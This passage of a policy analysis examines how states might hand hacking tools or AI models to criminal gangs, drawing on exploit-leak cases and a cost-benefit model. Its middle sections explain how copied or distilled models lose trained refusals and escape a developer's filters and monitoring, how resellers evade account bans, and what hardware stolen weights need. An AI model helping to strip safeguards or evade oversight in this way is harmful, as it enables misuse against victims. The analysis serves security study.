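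- In late November it appeared in Turkey, in activity that Google links to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance vendor. A different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026.
- From December at the latest, UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, used it on hacked Ukrainian websites.

Each of the three used the same exploits to install different spyware. Their copies of DarkSword also differed. The group in Saudi Arabia had a faulty loader (the code that picks the right exploit for a phone), and by the end of November it had added support for iOS 18.7. The Russian group started later, but its loader worked and its version only supported iOS up to 18.6. If the Russian group had got DarkSword from the group in Saudi Arabia, it would probably have had the newer exploit as well. It seems more likely that a common supplier sold separate copies to several customers,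 though Google has not identified one.

Google told Apple about the flaws in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by the release of iOS 26.3. Google did not report any purely criminal users, but SecurityWeek reported that DarkSword leaked on the code-sharing site GitHub. After that, a criminal would no longer have needed a supplier.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Outsiders know who used Coruna and DarkSword but not how they were sold, whereas in the case of Peter Williams they know about the sale but not the users. Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager of Trenchant, which sells exploits only to the United States and select allies. On 29 October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*,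 he admitted selling eight exploit components to a Russian exploit broker, a trader who buys exploits and resells them to governments or others.

Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reconstructs the dealings from court records. In April 2022 Williams opened an email account as "John Taylor", approached the broker Operation Zero and agreed to sell it an exploit for about $240,000. He signed a separate contract for each tool, including one worth $2 million in December 2023. The broker typically paid part of the price after checking that the code worked and the rest if it kept working. Williams once agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

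Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams copied it onto a portable hard drive, in Washington and in Sydney, and removed anything that identified him or the company. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its software, it had Williams oversee the internal inquiry. The company later fired one of his subordinates, who says he had leaked nothing. In June 2025 Williams sold one more exploit, for $500,000, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft. He confessed in August, when agents showed him their evidence.

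The contracts promised Williams up to $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia. On 24 February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The often-quoted loss of $35 million is uncertain because it comes from Williams's own estimate, given to the FBI, of what two of the eight tools were worth, as Zero Day later explained. Prosecutors asked for that much in restitution, but in May 2026 the court set the total at $11.3 million.

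Operation Zero advertises the Russian government as a customer, but nobody has shown publicly that it gave a Russian agency the tools it bought from Williams. Williams's lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that it would. While he was still selling, Williams found out that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russians, so at least one tool had probably already been passed on. He sold at least one more tool after learning this.

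On the day of the sentencing, the US Treasury sanctioned the broker Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. In *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale* (2026), the Treasury said that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it did not name. According to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), Zelenyuk had also set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around earlier sanctions on Russian banks.

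One of the associates, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, the ransomware gang whose leaked chats showed contact with the FSB. The Treasury said only that he had worked with Operation Zero, the broker that held American exploits, and that its customers "could" use its tools for ransomware. This doesn't show that Trickbot got any of the exploits. In the formal notice, OFAC (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office, listed Kucherov for supporting Zelenyuk and did not mention Trickbot.

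### Did Williams sell Coruna?

Williams's sale of Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker could explain how a suspected Russian group came to use Coruna in Ukraine, but these facts don't establish a link. Former employees say that Trenchant built at least part of Coruna. The dates also fit, since Williams began selling in 2022 and Coruna's programmers were still working on it in late 2023.

But the link is unproved. Prosecutors have not said publicly what the eight components were, and neither they nor the Treasury mentioned Coruna when they announced the sentence and the sanctions. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, and nothing public connects that company to Operation Zero. Even if Trenchant wrote Coruna, the kit could have leaked another way, such as through a government that had bought it or someone who captured it from an infected phone. Schneier on Security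 and *TechCrunch*, as cited by Pixel Envy, treat the route as unknown or speculative, and that still seems right.

| Tool | Maker | How it got out | Who had it afterwards | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | NSA (widely accepted, never confirmed by the agency) | The Shadow Brokers published it (proved); how they got it is unknown | Criminal cryptocurrency miners; North Korea and Russia (US and UK attributions) | 4 weeks from leak to WannaCry, 10 to NotPetya |
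| Coruna | Trenchant, at least in part (two anonymous sources) | Unknown | A surveillance company's customer, suspected Russian spies, criminals in China (Google's observations) | About 10 months from first to third known user |
| DarkSword | Unknown | Unknown, possibly a common supplier | Surveillance customers and suspected Russian spies (Google's observations) | Weeks |
| Williams's eight components | Trenchant | Williams sold them to Operation Zero (guilty plea) | At least one unnamed buyer (US Treasury) | Unknown |

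### What recurs

As with the Iranian hackers who sold access on the side, nobody in these cases had to decide to arm criminals, so a government that wanted to keep its best tools away from gangs could still end up supplying those gangs. Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant during the years he was stealing from it. He was authorized to use the secure network, and he oversaw the search for the thief. Companies that hold valuable AI models have employees with similar access.

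Brokers make this kind of loss worse because they let strangers trade. Williams did not need to know any Russian officers or gang members, and it is unclear whether Operation Zero knew who "John Taylor" was. Each resale also makes it harder to tell who supplied whom. Treasury officials accuse Operation Zero of courting foreign intelligence agencies and of trying to develop ways to extract personal data that people upload to chatbots. Extracting that data is very different from trading in stolen models, but a broker like Operation Zero would be an obvious place to sell a stolen model.

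Exposure did not end the danger either. WannaCry struck two months after Microsoft's fix, and the thieves using Coruna exploited flaws that Apple had fixed long before. In both cases, attackers also became less selective as the tool spread. The NSA presumably picked its targets with some care, but WannaCry hit hospitals. Coruna was first used in "highly targeted operations" and later against anyone who visited a fake exchange. One plausible reason is that spies have to use a secret tool sparingly, because they lose it when a victim discovers it. A criminal who buys the tool late, when it is already losing value, gains more by using it on as many people as possible.

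I would not put much weight on the exact pattern, though, and DarkSword does not clearly fit it. Researchers are much more likely to notice a tool when someone uses it indiscriminately. Exploits that stay with their first owner until they stop working don't become case studies, so we can't use these examples to estimate what share of government tools reach other users.

### The Khan network

The best-known precedent outside computing is the nuclear smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a company that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. He took home designs for the centrifuges and used them to build up Pakistan's own enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and a group of foreign businessmen sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Khan started as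 a trusted insider like Williams and later became a broker like Operation Zero.

A. Q. Khan's customers needed far more than centrifuge drawings. A centrifuge rotor spins faster than the speed of sound, and a slight imbalance can wreck it, so they also needed special metals, precise machine tools and people who had done the work before. Iran made its first deal with Khan's network in 1987 and announced its first low-enriched uranium in 2006. Libya began buying in the 1990s and obtained documents for a nuclear weapon, but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. The goods were also bulky enough to intercept. In October 2003, Western governments had the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya, diverted and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. By contrast, the EternalBlue exploit was used in an attack that hit hospitals in England four weeks after it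 was posted on a public web page.

Outsiders still cannot say for certain how much Pakistan's government knew, or whether Khan was carrying out state policy. Khan confessed on television in February 2004 and said he had acted without authorisation. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost at once. Khan later retracted the confession and said he had been a scapegoat, and many foreign analysts doubt that he could have shipped such equipment without the army's help. A government that lost an AI model, or gave one away, could also blame an employee acting without authorisation.

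### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A stolen AI model would be easier to move than a centrifuge because its weights are files. Its more important difference is from a stolen exploit, which stops working on every device whose owner installs the fix. The exploit's original owner can therefore limit the damage after a theft by telling the software's maker about the flaw, as the NSA seems to have done with EternalBlue. Without Microsoft's fix, WannaCry would have had many more computers to infect.

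Nobody can do this to model weights. Whoever has a copy can keep running it, and a model that is good at hacking can look for new flaws when the old ones are gone. They also wouldn't depend on the seller for updates, as Operation Zero depended on Williams. A stolen model does lose some of its value as defenders get better models and open-weight models catch up, but it keeps all the capabilities it had when it was stolen.

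Parts of an exploit can remain useful after the flaw is fixed, so the contrast is not quite absolute. Google warned that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can combine them with newly discovered flaws. Kaspersky's analysis shows that Coruna's developers did much the same after 2023, though they needed new flaws and skilled programmers to do it.

AI would also leave less evidence for investigators. Google could follow Coruna from one group to the next because every attack delivered the exploits to a phone or a browser, where researchers could collect and compare them. The same exposure may have let the Chinese group copy the NSA's tools. An attacker who runs a model on a private server sends the victim only the model's output. Victims could not copy the weights from that output, but researchers would also have a much harder time showing that a spy agency and a gang were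 using the same model.

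## In what forms can an AI capability be passed on?

Most of the ways a state could give a gang AI capability fall into six forms: copied model weights, access to a hosted model (for example, through a shared password), a distilled model, an agent framework, the products of a model (such as newly found exploits) and trained people. These forms differ in what the recipient needs to use them, whether the state can take the capability back, how easily the gang can pass it on, how quickly it becomes outdated and what evidence it leaves.

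### Copied weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gains "the nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them", according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. The giver can't withdraw the weights, and every copy is as good as the original. Nevo and colleagues count at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. They also judge that about a dozen ways of attacking an AI developer are feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. A gang that wants a closed model's weights may therefore need a state to steal them first.

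Moving the weights is fairly easy. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual learned numbers), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Moving it would take about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, or about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second. Developers rarely publish the size of their closed models, but some open-weight models are larger than this. *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in about four bits each. According to a user's test on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the files total about 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 35 hours to move at 100 megabits a second.

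The one-terabyte model would also fit on a single server. NVIDIA lists its H200, a common AI processor, with 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes. That leaves 128 gigabytes free for running the model.

### Running one copy or thousands of agents

The remaining memory limits how many agents can work at once, because a model has to store some data about every token (a word or part of a word) in the task so far. DeepSeek-V3, which was designed to keep this data small, needs about 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) cites reports that inputs for agents average 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. At 50,000 tokens, each agent needs 3.5 gigabytes, so the server has room for about 36 agents.

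In practice, the number of agents would be lower. The software in vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running a real one-trillion-parameter model, uses only 90 per cent of the memory by default. That would leave 15 gigabytes, enough for four agents. The guide lists 16 H200s, rather than eight, as a tested set-up.

Running thousands of agents requires a cluster. The table gives the minimum hardware that could hold them if all the processors share one copy of the weights, and what it would cost to rent at $2.30 an hour per processor, the price LMSYS assumed in 2025.

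| Agents at once | Working memory | With the weights | H200 processors | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.13 TB | 1.13 TB | 8 | $440 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 TB | 4.5 TB | about 32 | $1,800 |
| 10,000 | 35 TB | 36 TB | about 256 | $14,000 |

A gang that extorts millions of dollars could pay any of these bills. It would be harder to get hundreds of linked processors without attracting attention, and to run them well. If the gang just put a full copy of the model on each eight-processor server, it would need 28 servers for 1,000 agents, which is seven times as many processors as in the table.

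Agents that fit in memory can still run slowly. The engineers in the LMSYS test got 288,000 tokens a second from 128 H200s, but each request was only 2,000 tokens long, and they left long tasks for later. The Hugging Face user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 H200s got about 147 tokens a second across 54 simultaneous requests, or less than three tokens a second for each. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Kimi K3 is a bigger model and the user had not reached the machines' limit. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors for the model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*.

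A small operator can still make limited use of a large model with little hardware. Zhao and colleagues mention that the full DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, runs on a server costing about $10,000 at nearly 20 tokens a second. Hardware is also improving. AMD sells a processor with 288 gibibytes of memory (about 309 gigabytes), and eight of those can hold even Kimi K3. Stolen weights could therefore give a gang the equivalent of a few hackers who never tire almost at once, but the gang would need a data centre, or part of one, to attack thousands of victims at the same time.

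Using the weights also takes people who know how to run them. Public guides make this easier for open-weight models, whose developers publish the design. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model might have to rebuild the software around them. Once running, the model needs little upkeep and becomes outdated only as newer models surpass it. The theft itself leaves the clearest trace, because a company's defenders could notice a terabyte leaving its network.

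### Access to a hosted model

To use a hosted model, the recipient needs only an internet connection and an account, or a key (a secret code that lets software use the account). The developer pays for the processors and updates the model, so this kind of access hardly becomes outdated. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a Chinese company that redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

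The developer can also cut the recipient off, but banning one account doesn't stop the customer from using another. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one it lost. A stolen key may also keep working for longer than its owner would expect. In one criminal case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the thieves used a stolen key for about three weeks.

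Recipients can share or resell an account, but they cannot copy it like a file, because everyone using it draws on the same allowance. The resale market is still busy. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* reports discounts of 70 to 90 per cent on subscription prices. Buyers cannot be sure what they are getting. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial resellers, most of which had no verifiable identity and did not disclose which models they used. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* describes what appears to be the same audit, in which German researchers found that resellers often substituted a different model. One service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored only 37 per cent on a medical test.

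Hosted access leaves more evidence than any other form, because the developer can see the requests. Resellers make that evidence harder to interpret by putting many customers' requests through the same account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Resellers also often save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a gang that plans an attack through a reseller may be revealing its plans to strangers.

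A state that had stolen a model, or trained a good one, could keep the weights on its own servers and give a gang only a login. No outside developer could then block the gang's requests, and the state could read them all.

### How distillation works

A developer distils a model by training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves its answers and adjusts the student's weights until the student produces similar ones. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run.

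A developer who controls both models can copy more than the answers. Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the teacher gives one word 60 per cent and another 30, the student learns more from those numbers than from the chosen word alone. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard formula for this:

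total error = (1 − α) × error against the reference answers + α × gap between the two models' probabilities

With α set to 0.5, the two parts count equally. An outsider who uses a hosted model normally sees only the text it produces and has to work from that.

The student learns only what the training examples show, which is one reason some abilities transfer better than others. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a small student on a teacher's answers to 10,000 questions. The student solved 67.8 per cent of a set of competition maths problems when the answers included the teacher's working, but 31.4 per cent when they gave only the final result. Removing the working did not lower its programming score, probably because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind it. But the student was already a capable model before the experiment, so its programming score may not have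 come from the teacher. Jiang also used two related models and a very simple copying method.

How well a copied model performs also depends on the copying method. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares several methods and finds that none is best at everything. One did best on two tests of general knowledge and science but fell behind on maths. The method that best reproduced the original model's wording did not produce the most accurate copy.

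Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a distilled model can match its teacher's main test score and still be worse at checking its own work, recovering from its mistakes or knowing when it does not know. An agent needs these abilities in a long attack on a network, where many of its attempts will fail. A distilled model may therefore be better at answering questions about hacking than at hacking, though this is an inference because Wang's evidence comes from other tasks.

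Anthropic, by contrast, found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied conversations contained little about either. The company attributes this to the student learning general reasoning that it can apply to other subjects. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making distillation look dangerous, but its explanation is plausible and fits Jiang's maths result. The two findings can both be true, because a student may reason better about everything and still be less reliable than its teacher on long tasks.

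Distillation at scale needs many answers from the teacher and enough computing power to train the student. Jiang's 10,000 questions were enough for a small experiment, whereas Anthropic says that Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in about three months. Harvesting on that scale leaves a long record with the teacher's developer, who can block the accounts but can't take back the answers already collected. A gang that receives the finished student doesn't have to collect answers or train anything, because it gets a file that it can copy as freely as stolen weights and probably run on cheaper machines.

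### Why copies can lose their safeguards

The developer of a hosted model trains it to refuse some requests, runs separate filters on its servers to block others, and has staff watch for suspicious accounts. Someone who copies the weights avoids the filters and monitoring, and can weaken the trained refusals with further training.

A distilled model does not come with the teacher's filters, and the training can weaken refusals that the student already had. Budathoki and colleagues trained three small models on harmless instructions and answers. On one test, the student from Google's Gemma family complied with 16 per cent of harmful requests before the training and 51 per cent after it. The same student's rate rose by only 3 percentage points when the training examples left out the markers that normally separate the user's words from the model's.

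Training a model to refuse harmful requests can have the opposite effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make several small models safer by training them on the answers of a cautious OpenAI model. Overall, they became less safe. For one of them, the share of attempts to get round its refusals that succeeded rose from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent.

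Some good habits survive distillation. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models produced only slightly more toxic text than ordinary ones and were better at protecting private information, though they repeated stereotypes about twice as often. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) passed on a teacher's abilities while greatly reducing the transfer of a hidden preference for an animal, which stood in for a harmful trait. They want to use this to make models safer, but if abilities can be passed on without dispositions, a careless or hostile developer can also end up with a student model that has the teacher's abilities and few of its refusals.

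### Agent frameworks

An agent framework is ordinary software. It is small, easy to copy and impossible to recall, but it does nothing without a model. The recipient also needs enough skill to adapt it when models or targets change.

A state's private framework may add less than it seems, because good ones are already public. Anthropic says frameworks anyone can download now reproduce much of the method a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025. The choice between two competent frameworks can also make little difference. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on a set of programming tasks with the company's own framework and 67.3 with a public one. That result may not apply to hacking, and a framework containing an intelligence service's own methods could be more useful. It would also be more incriminating, since investigators who found it on a gang's server could compare it with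 the service's other tools.

### Exploits and other products

A state can also keep its model and hand over what the model produces, such as an exploit, malware or a list of weak points in a company's network. The recipient needs the skill to use these products but doesn't need any AI. Anyone can copy an exploit, but it becomes obsolete faster than any other form of transferred capability. The state can speed this up by reporting the flaw it exploits, as the NSA seems to have done with EternalBlue.

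AI changes the supply of exploits, because a state with a model that keeps finding flaws could give a gang one exploit at a time and stop whenever the gang misbehaved. However, each exploit helps with only part of an attack. Anthropic argues that the greater danger from AI is that it speeds up every stage, and a gang that receives only exploits gets little of that speedup.

An exploit leaves the most evidence with victims, though, as with Coruna, that evidence may not reveal the supplier.

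### Trained people

People can pass on knowledge that is not in any file, such as how to run a large model on unreliable hardware or what to do when an agent gets stuck. Customers of the Khan nuclear network needed experienced people as well as drawings, and a gang with stolen model weights would too. A person who changes sides must be paid a salary and still needs a model and machines. Their former employer can threaten or arrest them but cannot take back what they know. They can also teach others, though slowly. Particular tricks go out of date, but a good engineer keeps learning. People leave different traces from files, including travel, payments, job histories and online accounts.

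### Which form suits whom?

| Form | What the recipient needs | Can the giver withdraw it? | Can the recipient copy it? | How fast it ages | Main trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | A server or a cluster; engineers | No | Yes, perfectly | Slowly, as better models appear | The theft or transfer |
| Hosted access | An account or key; little skill | Yes, and so can the host | No, only share or resell it | Hardly, if the host updates the model | The host's records |
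| Distilled model | Usually a smaller machine; some skill | No | Yes, perfectly | Slowly, as better models appear | Mass questioning of the teacher |
| Agent framework | A model; skill to adapt it | No | Yes | As models and targets change | The code, if investigators find it |
| Exploits | Skill to use them; no AI | No, but can get the flaw fixed | Yes | Fast, once a fix appears | Code on victims' machines |
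| Trained people | Pay, machines and a model | Only by pressure or arrest | Slowly, by teaching | Slowly, if they keep learning | Payments, travel, contacts |

A state that wants control should prefer to host the model itself and give the gang remote access. The state can then monitor the gang's use, limit it and cut it off, and the gang never has a copy of the model to sell to a rival. The next best choice is to hand out exploits one by one.

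A state that wants deniability should prefer nearly the opposite, because the connection that lets it control a gang is also evidence against it. If police seize the gang's computers, a login to a government server is hard to explain away. Stolen weights would also suggest a state's involvement, since few other groups could have taken them. The easiest help to deny is something the gang could have found elsewhere, such as an exploit of a kind brokers already sell or a lightly modified public framework. A state could also pay for the gang's account with a commercial reseller, but the model's developer would then have a record of the requests.

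Weights are the most valuable thing for a criminal reseller to receive, but a gang would probably earn more by renting out access to the model than by selling the weights. The first buyer of the weights could copy the file and undercut the gang. Ransomware gangs already rent out their software in much the same way, and customers' fees would help pay for the processors needed to run the model. A single transfer from a state to one gang could then reach hundreds of other criminals who have had no contact with the state.

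## Would a state trust criminals with its best AI?

A gang that could rent out a state's AI model to other criminals would be a risk to the state as well as to the gang's victims. A government might still accept that risk if it got enough in return. Whether it would depends partly on what states want from criminal hackers and how those relationships go wrong.

### What criminals offer

Criminal hackers are already trained, earn their own income and often have access to hacked computers. Weber compares cyber proxies to the privateers of the 17th and 18th centuries, who served states that could not have reached their goals without them. Rob Dannenberg, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs, writes in The Cipher Brief's *The Problem with Proxies* that using proxies leaves victims with little legal recourse and builds relationships that the state could use in a future conflict. Hakmeh and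 colleagues add that proxies help insulate a state from sanctions. A state can also save money by using criminals' malware and hacked computers, and Leslie points out that its operations then look like ordinary crime.

These gains have limits. Hakmeh and colleagues find that Russia's cyber campaign against Ukraine, which used proxies extensively, has not achieved the strategic effects Moscow seems to have expected. They attribute this mostly to Ukraine's better defences and Western help, so the proxies may have performed well enough. But a government considering sharing a valuable model would still have to ask how much a better-equipped gang could change.

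### Why criminals are hard to control

In the principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and knows things the principal does not. Here the principal is the state and the agent is the gang. Before the deal, the state may not know whether a hacker is competent or already informs for a foreign police force, and afterwards it may not know whether the hacker has copied a tool and sold it.

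An employer with this problem can monitor the work, pay for results or threaten to fire people. These methods work less well with criminals. Monitoring creates messages and logs that connect the state to the crime, and payment gives little control over people who can earn more from extortion. The threat of arrest is stronger. Leslie describes how a state keeps leverage through selective enforcement, since it can at any time prosecute a hacker it has protected. But this works only on people within its reach, and a hacker who knows enough can threaten to expose the state. A gang member arrested on holiday abroad has an even better reason to talk, because the information may shorten a prison sentence.

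Leslie says that states want "both operational control and the appearance of non-control", but they can't fully have both.

In *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan describe two ways such a relationship can backfire. The first, which they call a Promethean dilemma, is that a government equips proxies with tools they could turn against it. The second is inadvertent escalation, in which proxies with wider ambitions or less restraint than their sponsor exceed their mandate and start a crisis the sponsor did not want.

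AI makes both dilemmas worse. A gang with a single exploit can threaten only the systems that have that flaw, whereas a gang with a strong model can look for flaws in whatever software its sponsor's own ministries and banks use. Even if the gang stays loyal, someone who buys or steals a copy of the model could use it against the sponsor. Escalation also becomes more likely because AI agents work fast and in large numbers. A handler may have time to intervene if a gang misjudges one target, but if the gang starts a hundred attacks overnight, the handler may not learn that one of them hit a hospital until the news reports it.

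### What happened with privateers

States faced a similar problem at sea for about six centuries. A privateer was a privately owned ship that a government licensed to attack its enemies in wartime. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) traces the English practice to 1243, when Henry III offered licences in exchange for half the profits.

Privateers did not always stop when the government wanted them to. Egloff's example is Walter Raleigh, who kept looting after James I had made peace with Spain. James eventually had him executed. When wars ended, some privateers joined the navy and others became pirates. English-speaking pirates then attacked the ships of India's Mughal ruler, who demanded that the English East India Company protect them. The company had to ask its own government for help against violence that England had once found useful.

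Governments gave up privateers slowly, and only when their interests changed. By the 1850s Britain had the world's largest navy and a huge merchant fleet to protect, and it feared that the United States could turn American merchant ships into raiders, so it pushed for the international agreement that abolished privateering in 1856. Strong states had invented privateering, but by then it had become a way for weak states to fight strong ones. If hacking follows the same course, states with the best AI and the most to lose from crime should be the first to drop their criminal partners, while weaker states keep them.

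The analogy has important gaps. A privateer carried a licence that showed whom he served, so privateering offered reach and profit but no deniability. Criminals in a safe haven are more like the pirates whom a ruler quietly tolerated. In a 2018 thesis, *Cybersecurity and non-state actors*, Egloff concludes that the most useful comparison is with the periods before the 18th century, when the state's relationship with private violence was less settled. A king could also refuse to renew a licence and send warships after anyone who ignored him, but a state would have less control over criminals to whom it gave an AI model, because the model could be copied.

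### Does deniability still pay?

If other governments no longer believe a state's denials, the state seems to lose one of its main reasons to use criminals. *Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) starts from the premise that a cyber-attack is worthwhile when it does the most damage at the least risk to the attacker. *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (Canfil, 2022) argues that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile. One reason to think so is that a denial depends on the victim finding some other explanation likely. Each exposed case makes the innocent explanation less likely next time, until governments suspect Moscow whenever a Russian gang attacks a ministry. The state then gets much of the blame and still has to put up with an unreliable partner.

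*Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018) had already made an argument that works as a reply. It distinguishes whether outsiders can see who is behind an operation from whether the government admits it, two things that people often confuse. Many famous covert operations were visible but unacknowledged. In the 1960s, for example, Britain backed a secret war against Egyptian forces in Yemen, and President Nasser knew enough about it to send its organisers a Christmas card.

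According to Cormac and Aldrich, such "implausible deniability" lets a state show resolve without forcing its opponent to respond in public. It also slows down alliances such as NATO, whose members have to agree on what happened. It can make the state look more powerful than it is, because people start to suspect its involvement everywhere. But they warn that covert action becomes less precise under these conditions, and harder to control once it is under way. Their cases are mostly paramilitary and political operations, and a government may not want the world to think it gave extortionists a powerful AI model, even as a show of strength.

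Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, tested how future officers react to deniable attacks. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. Depending on the version, the attackers were the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and they used either weapons or a cyber-attack.

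Using a proxy reduced the cadets' support for retaliating against Iran. When Iran's army was responsible, 27 per cent wanted a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were a group known to be sponsored by Iran, 7 per cent did, although 71 per cent of the cadets given that scenario thought the group's ties to Iran were strong.

However, about 41 per cent of the cadets chose to escalate after a cyber-attack, compared with 5 per cent after an armed one. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which leaves less room to escalate after an armed attack, but Sukin and Hedgecock show that the choices were not random. They conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more frequent but milder. The percentages may not carry over to presidents or to ransomware, which is nothing like the study's scenario. Still, the study supports Cormac and Aldrich's view that a denial can be useful without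 being believable.

### A simple model of the decision

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. A state hands over a capability if:

operational gain + value of deniability > (chance of leakage × cost of leakage) + (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

The gain should include only what the capability lets the gang do that a downloadable model would not, and that the state's own staff could not do equally well. Leakage means the capability reaches people the state did not choose. Exposure means other governments can show that the state supplied it.

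The numbers below are invented for illustration and have no unit. In this example, hosted access, which the state can revoke, gives the gang a little less than a copy of the model would, and connecting to the state's servers makes exposure somewhat more likely. A leak is much worse for the state if the gang has a copy, because the state can cut off a stolen login but not a copied file.

| | Copied weights | Revocable access |
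|---|---|---|
| Operational gain | 40 | 30 |
| Value of deniability | 10 | 5 |
| Leakage (chance × cost) | 0.5 × 200 = 100 | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |
| Exposure (chance × cost) | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 |
| Benefits minus expected costs | 50 − 120 = **−70** | 35 − 31 = **+4** |

With these numbers, the state keeps the weights and only just chooses to offer access. A 50 per cent chance of leakage could be realistic even if each gang is unlikely to leak the weights, because one leak is enough. If the state gave the weights to three gangs, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 49 per cent.

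The next table changes the assumptions.

| Change | Copied weights | Revocable access |
|---|---|---|
| None | −70 | +4 |
| Chance of exposure rises by 10 percentage points | −80 | −6 |
| Exposure costs nothing | −50 | +29 |
| Operational gain doubles | −30 | +34 |
| Gain doubles and exposure costs nothing | −10 | +59 |
| A leak costs a quarter as much | +5 | +8.5 |

Most of the expected loss from giving criminals revocable access comes from exposure, so the decision depends on how likely other states are to find out and how they would respond. With weights, most of the expected loss comes from leakage. Even a state that no longer cared about exposure and expected twice the gain would not share them. That state would share them if its loss from a leak were below 60 instead of 200, or if the chance of a leak fell below 15 per cent.

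A leak could do that little harm if the model were no longer the state's best. How much the gang gains depends on how far the model is ahead of free ones, while the harm a leak does to the state depends more on how far the model is behind the state's newest. A state with a much better model might therefore give the gang an old one that still beats anything it can download. If the gain were 30 and the harm from a leak only 20, the net result of handing over the old weights would be +10.

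The model treats leakage and exposure as separate, although a leaked file could also help to expose the state. It leaves out what the gang might do in return for a series of favours. Most importantly, it assumes that a single decision-maker weighs the drawbacks for the whole state, which is often false.

### Why a government would keep its best model

A state can get most of the benefit of sharing a frontier model with a criminal gang by offering the gang a login or a few exploits instead. This is the best reason for the state to keep the model to itself, and it would need an unusual reason to hand over the weights as well.

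A frontier model is also worth far more to a state than any one hacking campaign. The same weights may help the state's spies, weapons designers and companies, and a leak would give its rivals the same abilities. Even without a leak, gangs would reduce the model's value to the state. If the model finds a software flaw that an intelligence service wants to use quietly for years, a gang with the same model may find the flaw too and use it to attack thousands of companies, prompting the software's maker to fix it.

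The gang may do well enough with cheap open models, so the extra gain from a state's secret one could be modest. There is also no public case of a government deliberately giving its own hacking tools to a gang, even though those tools were much less valuable than a frontier model. This suggests that a state would be unlikely to share its best AI, but it is not conclusive, because a successful secret transfer would not become public.

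### Why some states might share anyway

A state at war may be more willing to trust criminals with its best AI. Egloff shows how Britain relaxed its terms when it needed more privateers. During the War of the Spanish Succession, Queen Anne's government let them keep all their profits, and in 1744 George II pardoned prisoners who volunteered. A government that fears defeat may care little about what a gang does with a model in five years' time. If it is already under heavy sanctions, it also has less to lose from exposure. The problem comes after the war, because a state can stop issuing privateering licences but cannot recall a model's weights.

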